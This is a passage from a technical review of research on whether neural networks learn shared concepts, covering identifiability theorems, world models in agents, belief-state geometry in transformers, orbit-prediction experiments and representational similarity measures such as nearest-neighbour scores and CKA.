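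p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′.

GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers have this form. Suppose two such models have the same M and give the same probabilities for every input, and their outputs are diverse enough that the differences between the lists g(y) point in M independent directions. Then there is a single invertible matrix A such that f′(x) = A f(x) for every input.

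The proof starts by dividing the probability of one output, a, by that of another, b. The denominators cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is (g(a) − g(b))·f(x). Both models must give the same value for this logarithm. M suitable pairs of outputs give M equations, which have exactly one solution for the M unknown numbers in f(x). The representations in both models are therefore linear functions of the same M log-ratios, and so of each other.

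Suppose a weather model has three outputs (sun, rain and snow) and M = 2. Let r be the log-ratio of rain to sun and s that of snow to sun. One network might represent a day as (r, s) and another as ((r + s)/2, (r − s)/2). The second network has a number that compares rain with snow, while the first has to subtract s from r to get one, but a linear probe can find the comparison in either network.

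This theorem rules out a scrambled copy of the concept, which the translation theorem for natural latents doesn't. It doesn't determine the separate concepts, since any invertible mixture of the M numbers is allowed. It also applies only to the last layer. By the argument above, f(x) there is little more than the model's output probabilities in another form, so two networks could compute it in quite different ways. Extending such theorems to earlier layers is still an open problem.

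No two separately trained networks make exactly the same predictions. Roeder and colleagues found that the representations of real networks came closer to being linear transformations of one another with more data, larger networks and more training. But Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that nearly equal predictions don't guarantee similar representations.

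Nielsen and colleagues start with a classifier whose inputs form clusters, one for each label. A second classifier has the same clusters in a different order, so each cluster has different neighbours. If both classifiers are very confident, each gives nearly all the probability to the correct label. They disagree only about which wrong labels are slightly more likely than others, and this hardly affects the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions. As the researchers made the classifiers more confident, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. A measure of linear similarity that equals 1 for a perfect match never rose above 0.001.

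Something similar happened in image classifiers trained on ten kinds of object. The truck cluster lay between the car and ship clusters in one network, and between the car and horse clusters in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss, but their linear similarity was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the networks had to fit ten classes into a two-dimensional representation and their predictions weren't especially close (the divergence was about 1.1). On a simple artificial task, wider networks had more similar representations, so greater size may reduce the problem.

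A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), proved that two models' representations must be similar if their logits are close. Logits depend on the ratios between tiny probabilities, which have little effect on the divergence. If no output has a probability below τ, a small divergence limits the squared distance between logits, but only to (4/τ)(ln τ)² times the divergence. For a language model with 50,000 possible tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.01 would then allow a squared distance of more than 200,000.

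This matters in practice because developers often train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher" by reducing the divergence between their predictions. Nielsen and colleagues found that such a student could match its teacher's predictions and still lack concepts that a linear probe could find in the teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved those concepts better.

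As with the cable in the previous section, the problem comes from outcomes to which at least one model assigns very low probability. A superhuman system might closely match people's predictions on ordinary cases but make quite different predictions about rare ones.

Other theorems relate representations to the hidden concepts behind the data. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) and *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) assume that hidden concepts generate both a text and its next word. If the text almost determines the concepts, and the next word depends on the text only through them, a language model's representation is approximately a linear mixture of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities. This would help explain why linear probes work. But the whole text, treated as a single concept, would also meet both conditions, so they don't explain why the concepts would be ones that people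 use.

In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) aim to recover the separate concepts by comparing classes, such as images of sharks and images of turtles. They prove that if the classes are diverse enough, the hidden concepts are identifiable even if nobody knows what kind of function turns them into images. When the classes are less varied, some of the concepts may still be identifiable.

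*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* assumes that concepts are independent within a class. For example, wings and feathers go together across animals, but under this assumption they are independent among birds. Yet birds with large wings tend to have long feathers. The method also needs someone to supply the classes, which is a drawback if the aim is to find concepts that people don't have.

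These theorems predict little about stronger learners, because a superhuman system's predictions would differ from those of weaker systems and its M would probably be larger. At most, one could expect models trained on the same text to become more alike as they approach the true next-word probabilities, provided their logits also converge. A system that learned by pursuing goals might not approach those probabilities at all.

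### What competence forces an agent to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a varied set of long tasks must have learned how its environment works.

They consider an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of steps. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ for goals up to depth n if, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

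An agent's behaviour can reveal what it knows. Suppose a robot has a lever that opens a door 70% of the time. Before the robot starts, an experimenter has it choose between trying to make the door open more than k times in 100 pulls and trying to make it open at most k times. A good agent picks "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. It switches when k is close to 70, so anyone who watches its choices can estimate the probability without looking inside the robot.

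Richens and colleagues use choices of this sort to estimate every transition in the environment. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the lever, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent with n = 101, 0.092 for an agent that does half as well as possible with the same n, and 0.0065 for a perfect agent with n = 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must have accurate knowledge if it can pursue long enough goals at all.

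The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that the optimal behaviour of such agents need not reveal anything about the probabilities. The theorem also requires little knowledge of rare events. If a transition happens once in a thousand tries, a perfect agent with n = 101 may misjudge its probability by 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. The agent could perform as well as the theorem requires while assuming the event never happens.

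The researchers also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, which shrank roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The result is encouraging, but an environment with 20 states is tiny. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) has since extended the theorem to partly hidden environments and to less general agents.

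A capable agent may not know what causes what. Suppose a dial and a lamp in its environment always change together. The agent can pursue any goal in that environment without knowing whether the dial controls the lamp or the lamp controls the dial. But if someone cut the wire between them, the agent would need to know which controlled the other. In an earlier theorem, Richens and Everitt (2024) showed that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes in its environment must have learned a causal model.

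The theorems barely constrain the agent's concepts. The experimenter supplies the list of states, and the method recovers the probabilities of moving between them. An agent might store this knowledge as a compact physical theory or spread it across a huge table of what to do in each situation. Richens and colleagues also note that they prove the knowledge is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

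What an agent must know also depends on the choice of goals. No agent could meet goals about the exact paths of gas molecules for long, but an agent might meet many goals about pressure and temperature. By the theorem, that agent would have to know how those quantities behave, but it would not have to know anything about the molecules. This supports Harwood's claim that goals shape concepts. It also supports Wentworth's reply, because agents with different but very broad sets of goals would need much of the same knowledge.

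### Which theories can researchers test?

Researchers can test whether real systems meet each theorem's conditions and whether its guarantee is strong enough to be useful. The table applies most of the earlier requirements for a testable theory.

| Requirement | Condensation | Identifiability | World models in agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | Someone chooses the questions | The model's outputs supply them | Someone lists the states and actions |
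| Error | Bounds work best for well-separated concepts | Close logits are enough, but a small divergence is not | An explicit formula, weak for rare events |
| Discreteness | Separate latents, each with its own tags | Any linear mixture, unless classes help to separate the concepts | Only the states already on the list |
| Encoding and cost | Ignores computation | A linear map converts one representation into the other | Places no limits on the internal form |
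| Scope | Any mind that condenses the same observables well | Models of one form with the same M and nearly the same logits | Any agent competent at long goals |

Identifiability is the easiest of these theories to test on current models. Researchers could run two models with the same vocabulary and the same M on the same text, then measure the distance between their logits and how well a linear map converts one model's representations into the other's. The mathematical guarantee may often be too weak to matter, as the 2025 version was for the image classifiers, but the measurements would still show whether models with closer logits have more similar representations in practice.

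Condensation is harder to apply. Researchers can already score the features they extract from small language models, but they also have to decide which words each feature is about. A feature could be about any non-empty set of words, which gives 255 possibilities for eight words and about 10^15 for 50. The most informative experiment would check whether the features of two separately trained networks correspond when both sets of features score well. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

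The method for agents needs only their choices, so it would work even on a model whose internals are secret. A board game would be a natural place to start, because its states are easy to list. Outside games, listing the states becomes a serious obstacle, because the experimenter wouldn't know to include a distinction that a superhuman agent relied on but people had never made.

The theorem about agents is the only one of these with capability in its formula, and the same formula applies to agents that are better than people. It predicts that more capable agents will have more accurate knowledge of how their environment behaves. Two highly capable agents should therefore agree closely about most of what will happen, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires this kind of agreement to translate one agent's concepts into another's. Combining the two results would link competence to shared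 concepts, but the translation theorem requires exact agreement, and competence guarantees only approximate agreement, with the largest relative errors on rare events. Nobody has yet proved a version that closes this gap.

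## Experiments on networks trained on data of known structure

With simulated data, researchers can predict what a network will learn before they train it. Some of these predictions have proved correct in fine detail. In other experiments, networks predicted their data almost perfectly without learning what the researchers expected.

### Belief states

Suppose a machine prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats this forever. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know whether the machine is about to print the 0, the 1 or the random bit. These are the machine's three hidden states. The machine is an example of a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and prints a symbol at each step.

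The best a reader can do is to give each hidden state a probability and update the probabilities after every symbol. At the start, each state has a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is a 1, it was either the fixed 1 (probability 1/3) or a random bit that came up 1 (probability 1/6). The reader should therefore be two-thirds sure that the random bit comes next and one-third sure that the 0 does. In general, the new list of probabilities after a symbol x is

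η′ = ηTₓ / (the sum of the entries of ηTₓ),

where η is the old list and Tₓ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each hidden state to each other one while printing x.

Researchers call this list a belief state. Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. Every text the machine might print gives the reader a belief state, and so a point in the triangle. Each hidden Markov model therefore has its own pattern of points.

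Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that this pattern would appear inside a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, even if it was trained only to predict the next symbol. They tested this on a process with three hidden states and three symbols, whose belief states form a fractal. They recorded the trained network's activations, 64 numbers for each position in a sequence, and used linear regression to find the plane that best matched the belief states. The activations projected onto that plane showed the fractal.

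With 64 numbers to combine, a regression might find a match by luck, so the researchers fitted it on 20% of the data and checked it on the rest, where it worked about as well. When they shuffled which belief state went with which text, the regression put every point near the middle of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so it didn't come from the architecture alone.

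An experiment with a second process tested whether the network kept more information than it needed to predict the next symbol. In the machine above, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after both "01" and "10". But after "01" the reader knows that the random bit comes next, and after "10" the reader doesn't. The second process prints two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations (R² = 0.95), while next-symbol predictions explained only 31%.

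The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all of that network's layers. The identifiability theorems cover only the last layer, and a probe on that layer would have missed much of what the network represented.

A belief state contains everything the past reveals about the future, so it mediates between the two. But it usually isn't a natural latent, because it can't be worked out from the future alone. The result therefore supports the general idea that data determine representations more than it supports Wentworth and Lorell's theory.

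The mathematics didn't require the match to be linear. A hand-built network has since predicted the second process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly, so the linear form probably comes from training. The 2024 experiments also didn't show that the network used its belief states. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) identified an updating procedure that works through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a study of interacting hidden processes, found that replacing the network's belief about one process with a different belief could steer it separately from the others.

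### Separate processes, separate concepts

Belief states grow quickly with the number of processes they cover. Five processes with three hidden states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a belief about all of them together takes 242 numbers. Five separate beliefs take two numbers each, or ten in total, and lose no information if the processes are independent.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on five such processes. They gave each combination of outputs its own arbitrary symbol, 432 in all, so nothing about a symbol revealed that it had five parts. The number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in a network's activations should be ten if it tracked the processes separately and 135 if it tracked them jointly. The measured number started at about 100 and settled at 11. The dimensions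 for different processes were also nearly at right angles to one another.

The researchers then replaced some of the symbols with random ones. Because a reader can't tell which symbols are real, the beliefs about the five processes become linked, and keeping them separate no longer gives the best predictions. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was strong, the representations later expanded and the predictions improved. RNNs and LSTMs, older networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time, showed a similar tendency, though less cleanly when the networks were wider.

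These results are some of the best evidence that networks learn discrete concepts, which the theory of natural abstraction depends on. But few things in the real world are completely independent, and these networks lost some of the separation between their concepts when further training favored it. A more capable system might likewise represent concepts less separately than people do.

### Why the months form a circle

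Language models represent the twelve months as a circle in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this circle from how often two months appear near each other in text, which depends only on how far apart they are in the year.

The four seasons are a smaller example. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its neighbours and 0 with its opposite. The real measure of association is roughly the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Word-embedding models, which give each word a list of numbers based on the words around it, learn the strongest patterns in the table of these associations. These patterns are the table's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

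In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the strongest pattern is (1, 1, 1, 1), but it doesn't distinguish the seasons. The next two are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with an eigenvalue of 1. If we use them as coordinates, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). These four points are evenly spaced around a circle. The last pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of only 0.2, so a model with few dimensions would leave it out.

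For the twelve months of the year, the patterns are waves that rise and fall once a year, twice a year and so on, and the slowest waves are the strongest. A similar calculation gives a rippled open curve for historical years. The predicted shapes closely matched those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of a large language model.

Karkada and colleagues then removed every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics. The months' embeddings still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the numbers from one to seventeen were not. This fits the redundant information hypothesis well, because one can work out the time of year from many different parts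 of the text, and the models learned it.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof from cyclic symmetry to many other kinds, including the symmetry between musical chords that explains why chord embeddings contain the circle of fifths.

The proofs apply to word embeddings, in which each word has one fixed representation. They don't explain how a language model separates the month "May" from the verb, or how it represents hierarchies such as animal, dog and poodle. The researchers also measured the structure of this text instead of creating it. Since people wrote the text, the result can't show whether a system that learned about the seasons from a thermometer would represent them the same way, though its data would presumably have the same symmetry.

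### How a concept changes during training

A probe for a concept is most useful if it works in new contexts. Imagine a network that processes images of red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting its average representation of red circles from that of red squares gives a direction for shape, and doing the same with the blue images gives another. If the two directions are parallel, a shape probe trained on red images will also work well on blue ones. The cosine of the angle between the directions measures how closely they align. It is 1 if they are parallel, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite.

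Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, found exact formulas for how this cosine changes during training in a simplified network without the usual nonlinear steps. The result depends on how strongly the data distinguish mixed categories, such as "red square or blue circle", compared with how strongly they distinguish shape. Call this ratio ν₁ for the images and ν₂ for the answers the network learns to give. With one hidden layer, the cosine ends at

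(1 − √(ν₁ν₂)) / (1 + √(ν₁ν₂)).

If ν₁ is 0.5 and ν₂ is 0.08, the square root of their product is 0.2 and the final cosine is 0.67. With eight hidden layers, the more general formula gives a cosine of 0.82 for the same data.

The cosine also depends on the size of the initial weights. When they are very small, it gets close to 1 and can stay there for a very long time before declining towards its final value. With large initial weights, it never gets that high. Two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data, could therefore represent shape differently because their weights started at different sizes or because one was trained for less time.

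To check this in a more realistic setting, Yang and colleagues trained small ResNets, a standard kind of image network, on pictures of coloured shapes and averaged the results over 20 random starts. As predicted, larger initial weights lowered the highest cosine reached in training, deeper networks ended with higher cosines, and later layers had higher cosines than earlier ones. The experiment tested only the direction of these effects, not their exact sizes, because the ResNets broke several of the theory's assumptions.

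Nonlinear steps can change the outcome. If the answers depend cleanly on shape, the linear network always ends with a cosine of 1. For a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the theory gives a cosine that depends on the images and approaches −1 in the worst case. In that case, a probe trained on red images would tend to call blue squares circles.

The theory also implies that two common nonlinear steps weaken parallel directions. When the researchers skipped such a step late in Gemma 4, a language model from Google, the cosine rose for all 18 pairs of languages they tried. Probes became about one percentage point more accurate on average, a small gain, but one the theory predicted for a large model. However, the researchers chose the concepts themselves, and the exact solutions cover only two concepts at a time. The solutions can be used to predict when a given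 concept will have a consistent direction, but not which concepts a network will have.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained on such paths would also arrive at Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

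They then fine-tuned the network, training it further to output the force on each planet. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The program found a different formula for each sample of systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a model that had the true masses, positions and velocities as inputs.

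*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that the network would learn to cope with its own errors.

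Their network's representations depended on how many past positions it was given. With the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's location and velocity. The network given 100 positions predicted distant positions better.

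This changes how the 2025 result should be interpreted but doesn't overturn it. Liu and colleagues' planets all orbited the same fixed sun, so the force depended only on position and the network never had to infer a mass. They also used linear probes, which are an easier test than asking a network to apply a law to a new task. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to repeating the original test. It measured the cosine between the predicted and true directions of the force after brief fine-tuning. The cosine averaged 0.337 for an ordinary network and 0.544 for one that used positions relative to the star and had an extra training objective about how its representation of each planet changed over time. When the star's mass doubled, the better network's score fell to 0.413. These figures come from a single pretraining run of each network, and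 neither network learned anything like a general law.

Theories of natural abstraction should perhaps have predicted the ellipse. An orbit's size, shape and orientation stay the same, and any long enough stretch of the path reveals them, whereas the force changes all the time. They connect distant parts of the path much as energy connects the early and late states of a gas. Nobody seems to have made this prediction before the experiment, so it deserves little credit, but researchers could test the idea by adding a third body that slowly distorts the orbits. A single ellipse would then no longer describe the whole path, and a network that sees long stretches of it should come to rely on something else.

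Some data can't reveal the underlying law to any learner. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an object in a circular orbit. A force that weakens with the square of the distance can produce the same motion as one that grows in proportion to distance. Even an endless, perfect recording of that orbit wouldn't distinguish the two forces. Releasing the object from rest twice as far out would, because one force would initially pull it eight times as hard as the other. A theory of natural abstraction therefore has to take into account which situations the learner has seen. The 2025 network's failure can't be explained this way, though, because that network saw elongated orbits of many sizes.

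Whether a system tracks even energy, the easiest concept to predict for the gas, depends on how far ahead it has to forecast. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) found that networks could approximate the motion of simulated objects while breaking the conservation of energy. Within each generated path, the energy varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the real simulation. This ratio exaggerates the error because the true energy hardly varies. Still, a network can forecast well over a short time without tracking energy, the quantity that matters most for long forecasts.

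### One family of circuits, many members

Whether two networks have learned the same thing can depend on how abstractly one describes them. Early experiments on groups, which are sets of operations that one can combine and undo, showed this. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group, as do the hours of a clock under addition.

A network can add two times on a clock with 113 hours by placing the hours around a circle and adding their angles. It can put consecutive hours next to each other, or two or three places apart, and so on. There are 56 different arrangements that work equally well. If two networks each used five arrangements chosen at random, they would have fewer than one in common on average.

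In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine the elements of various mathematical groups. All the networks seemed to use methods from one family, but which of these methods a network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. The researchers called this mixed evidence for universality.

Other researchers then questioned this description. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered networks trained on similar tasks and explained them using subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full one. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) gave a unified account, supported by proofs about the networks' behavior. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja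 and colleagues (2025) argued that networks that had seemed to use different algorithms for addition on a clock were all using the same one, related to a classical theorem about remainders.

A vague enough description would make any two networks look alike. McCracken and colleagues avoided this problem by deriving and then confirming a prediction that the number of features a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) goes further and aims to compute, before training starts, what a network will learn.

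The less abstract level can matter more for safety. Someone who had found the circles in one network would know what kind of structure to look for in another, but a probe copied from the first probably wouldn't work on the second.

### The same picture from different networks

The clearest evidence that behaviour doesn't determine representation comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Each picture is the output of a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Researchers can display every unit's output at every pixel, so they can see the network's whole representation at once.

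*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared these networks with ones trained to produce the same pictures by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. In the bred network for a butterfly, units corresponded to the butterfly's parts and symmetry, while those in the trained network formed a disorderly patchwork. Small changes to the weights of a bred network tended to alter its picture in sensible ways, but similar changes to a trained network damaged the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' representations fractured and entangled, and suspect that such representations are common in deep learning.

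The pixels are the only possible inputs to these networks, so no further test of their outputs could have revealed the difference. But when the networks learn something new, the well-organised ones are less prone to losing old abilities, according to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026).

Gradient descent may not be the only cause of fractured networks. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) found that it can also produce well-organised networks, but only in a narrow range of depths and numbers of connections. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the breeding with AI models in place of the human visitors. A network bred to draw a skull was less fractured than the trained ones, but it had no neat controls for changes such as opening the mouth. The bred networks also grew new units and connections,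 while the trained ones had a fixed structure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

A network that draws one picture never has to handle a new example, so it gains nothing from encoding the fact that a butterfly's wings match. The networks trained on the five hidden processes had to handle a huge variety of sequences, and they separated the parts. Variety in the data may protect against fracturing, but nobody has yet shown how much is enough.

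### What decides the outcome

The training objective seems to determine which information a network must keep. Predicting a hidden Markov model's output as well as possible in the long run requires distinguishing the model's belief states, so a network that predicts nearly perfectly must contain them in some form. Predicting a planet's orbit doesn't similarly require representing the force on the planet, since Kepler's ellipses also give excellent predictions. A theory that forecast only what optimal prediction requires would have been right in both cases.

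How the network arranges that information is harder to predict. It depends on the number of layers, the kind of units, the format of the input, the size of the initial weights and the length of training. The successful theories in this area include at least some of these factors in their formulas. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems include none of them, which may be why they are of so little help in deciding where in a network to look for a concept.

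A network can also contain information that it doesn't use for new tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on transcripts of the board game Othello until at least about 90% of their moves were legal. Then they fine-tuned the networks on small, made-up tasks in which the right answer depended only on the position of the pieces. They scored how well each network told different positions apart, with 1 as a perfect score. A transformer trained on the transcripts scored 0.62, while one with no earlier training scored 0.84. The networks trained on transcripts tended to give the same answer for positions that allowed the same next moves.

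This result is compatible with the belief-state experiments, in which a network kept distinctions that made no difference to the next symbol. A linear probe shows only that the information is there, whereas fine-tuning shows what the network relies on when it learns something new. A network can easily contain information that it doesn't rely on. Probes may be enough for reading a system's concepts, but predicting how the system will behave in an unfamiliar situation requires evidence of what it relies on.

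### From toy data to real text

The belief-state experiments of 2024 used at most five hidden states and three symbols. A language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens, and a full belief state for human language would need far more numbers than the model's activations contain. The model would have to compress its beliefs, and the theory doesn't yet specify what it would discard.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) starts to close this gap by testing existing language models on very long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. After 15,000 symbols, linear probes could recover the belief states, and they beat the control probes by roughly the margin that theory predicted. But each sequence had its own probe, so the result doesn't show that the models encode belief states the same way across sequences.

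*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid a variable with eight states, arranged in a ring, in text that reads fairly normally. A network trained on the text represented the correct probabilities for the variable's states. But R² was only about 0.08 lower for a control network that had seen the eight states just as often without learning how they follow one another. Most of the match therefore came from recognising the current state in the recent words rather than from tracking the hidden process.

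The search for belief states that nobody planted has produced even less. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents among the features of a large language model. Such shapes can also arise by accident, when several features each cover a different part of an ordinary variable. In tests, only one candidate both helped to predict the text and had the expected effect when changed. The tools may be poor, or such shapes may be rare in real models, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

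Toy data have another limitation that larger experiments won't remove. Their designers already have all the concepts needed to describe them, so a network can't reveal a better one unless the designers have overlooked something. Splitting the work between two teams could bring the experiments closer to the problem of predicting concepts that humans lack. The first team would design an environment around a concept unfamiliar to the second, and the second would have to predict and then find that concept using only the theory, the raw data and the trained network.

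## Comparing independently trained models

For a simulated machine, researchers could work out in advance what a network ought to learn. They can't do this for photographs and ordinary text, but they can compare networks that different teams trained separately. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, capable networks should resemble one another even when their designs and data differ. Many do, but researchers spent much of 2026 arguing about how to measure the resemblance, and it is still unclear how much of it comes from the world itself.

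### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when they have different objectives and learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough learner should be able to work out the reality that produces them.

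They give three reasons to expect this. Each task a network must perform rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that performs many tasks. A larger network is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the options further. These reasons apply only to systems that do many things. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins may work with shortcuts that no other system needs. Wentworth added much the same condition in his reply to Harwood about differing goals.

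Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more of 19 benchmark tasks were more alike. They also gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the pictures. Language models whose arrangements were closer to a vision model's also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. However, the highest similarity between a vision model and a language model was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real disagreement.

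### An argument from co-occurrence

Their theoretical argument starts with an idealized world, a sequence of events in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one word. Suppose rain and umbrellas each make up 10% of events. If they had nothing to do with each other, 1% of nearby pairs would consist of rain followed by an umbrella. Suppose the real figure is 4%. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two events a and b measures this excess:

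PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

which here is log 4, or about 1.4.

Some networks learn by contrast, which means they learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. Huh and colleagues show that an ideal network of this kind represents each observation as a list of numbers, and that multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the PMI of the two observations plus a constant. Since every event has one picture and one word, the pictures co-occur as often as the words do. A network trained only on pictures and a network trained only on words should therefore learn the same table of similarities. Karkada and colleagues explained the circle of months with the same kind of association.

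The researchers also tried this on colours. They got roughly the same arrangement from which colours occur together in photographs as from which colour words occur together in text.

The proof depends on the one-to-one match. If a camera can't distinguish umbrellas from parasols, the two become a single category in the images, and that category's PMI with rain will differ from the PMI of umbrellas with rain in the text. Some sentences, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", have no matching picture. Huh and colleagues therefore suggest that the information two sources share limits how similar the representations can become. In line with this, more detailed captions gave higher similarity scores.

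### Nearest neighbours and CKA

Unit 5 in one network has no particular connection with unit 5 in another, and the networks may not even have the same number of units. Researchers therefore give both networks the same inputs and compare how they arrange them. Suppose three very small networks each describe five pictures by a single number:

| Picture | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
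| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Van | 11 | 4 | 13 |
| Bus | 13 | 42 | 11 |

The mutual nearest-neighbour score finds each picture's k nearest neighbours in both networks, then averages over all pictures the fraction of neighbours that the networks share. Let k be 1. In A, the cat and the dog are nearest to each other, as are the car and the van, and the bus is nearest to the van. The same is true in B, so A and B score 1, even though B puts the bus far from everything else. In C, the car and the bus are nearest to each other, and the van is nearest to the bus. Only the cat and the dog have the same nearest neighbour as in A, so A and C score 2/5.

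Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole arrangement. One first subtracts the average from each network's numbers and makes a table of the similarities between all pairs of pictures. If K and L are the tables for two networks, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

A score of 1 means the arrangements are the same apart from a rotation and an overall change of scale. When each picture has only one number, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation. CKA is 0.39 for A and B, because the distant bus dominates B, and 0.95 for A and C, because both put the animals far from the vehicles.

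The two measures therefore give opposite verdicts on which network resembles A. A CKA of exactly 1 would guarantee identical neighbours, but 0.95 doesn't.

Huh and colleagues preferred to compare nearest neighbours because the exact similarity between very different things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. This is reasonable, since a concept mostly groups similar things together. But they also tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, so the strength of their conclusion depended on the choice of measure.

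### Correcting for chance

Even unrelated networks score above zero on both measures. If someone shuffled the labels on B's five pictures, each picture would still have a one in four chance of keeping its nearest neighbour. For 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The best score between pictures and captions was 0.16, which means that the two models shared 1.6 of ten neighbours on average, compared with 0.1 by chance, so the resemblance is weak but not accidental.

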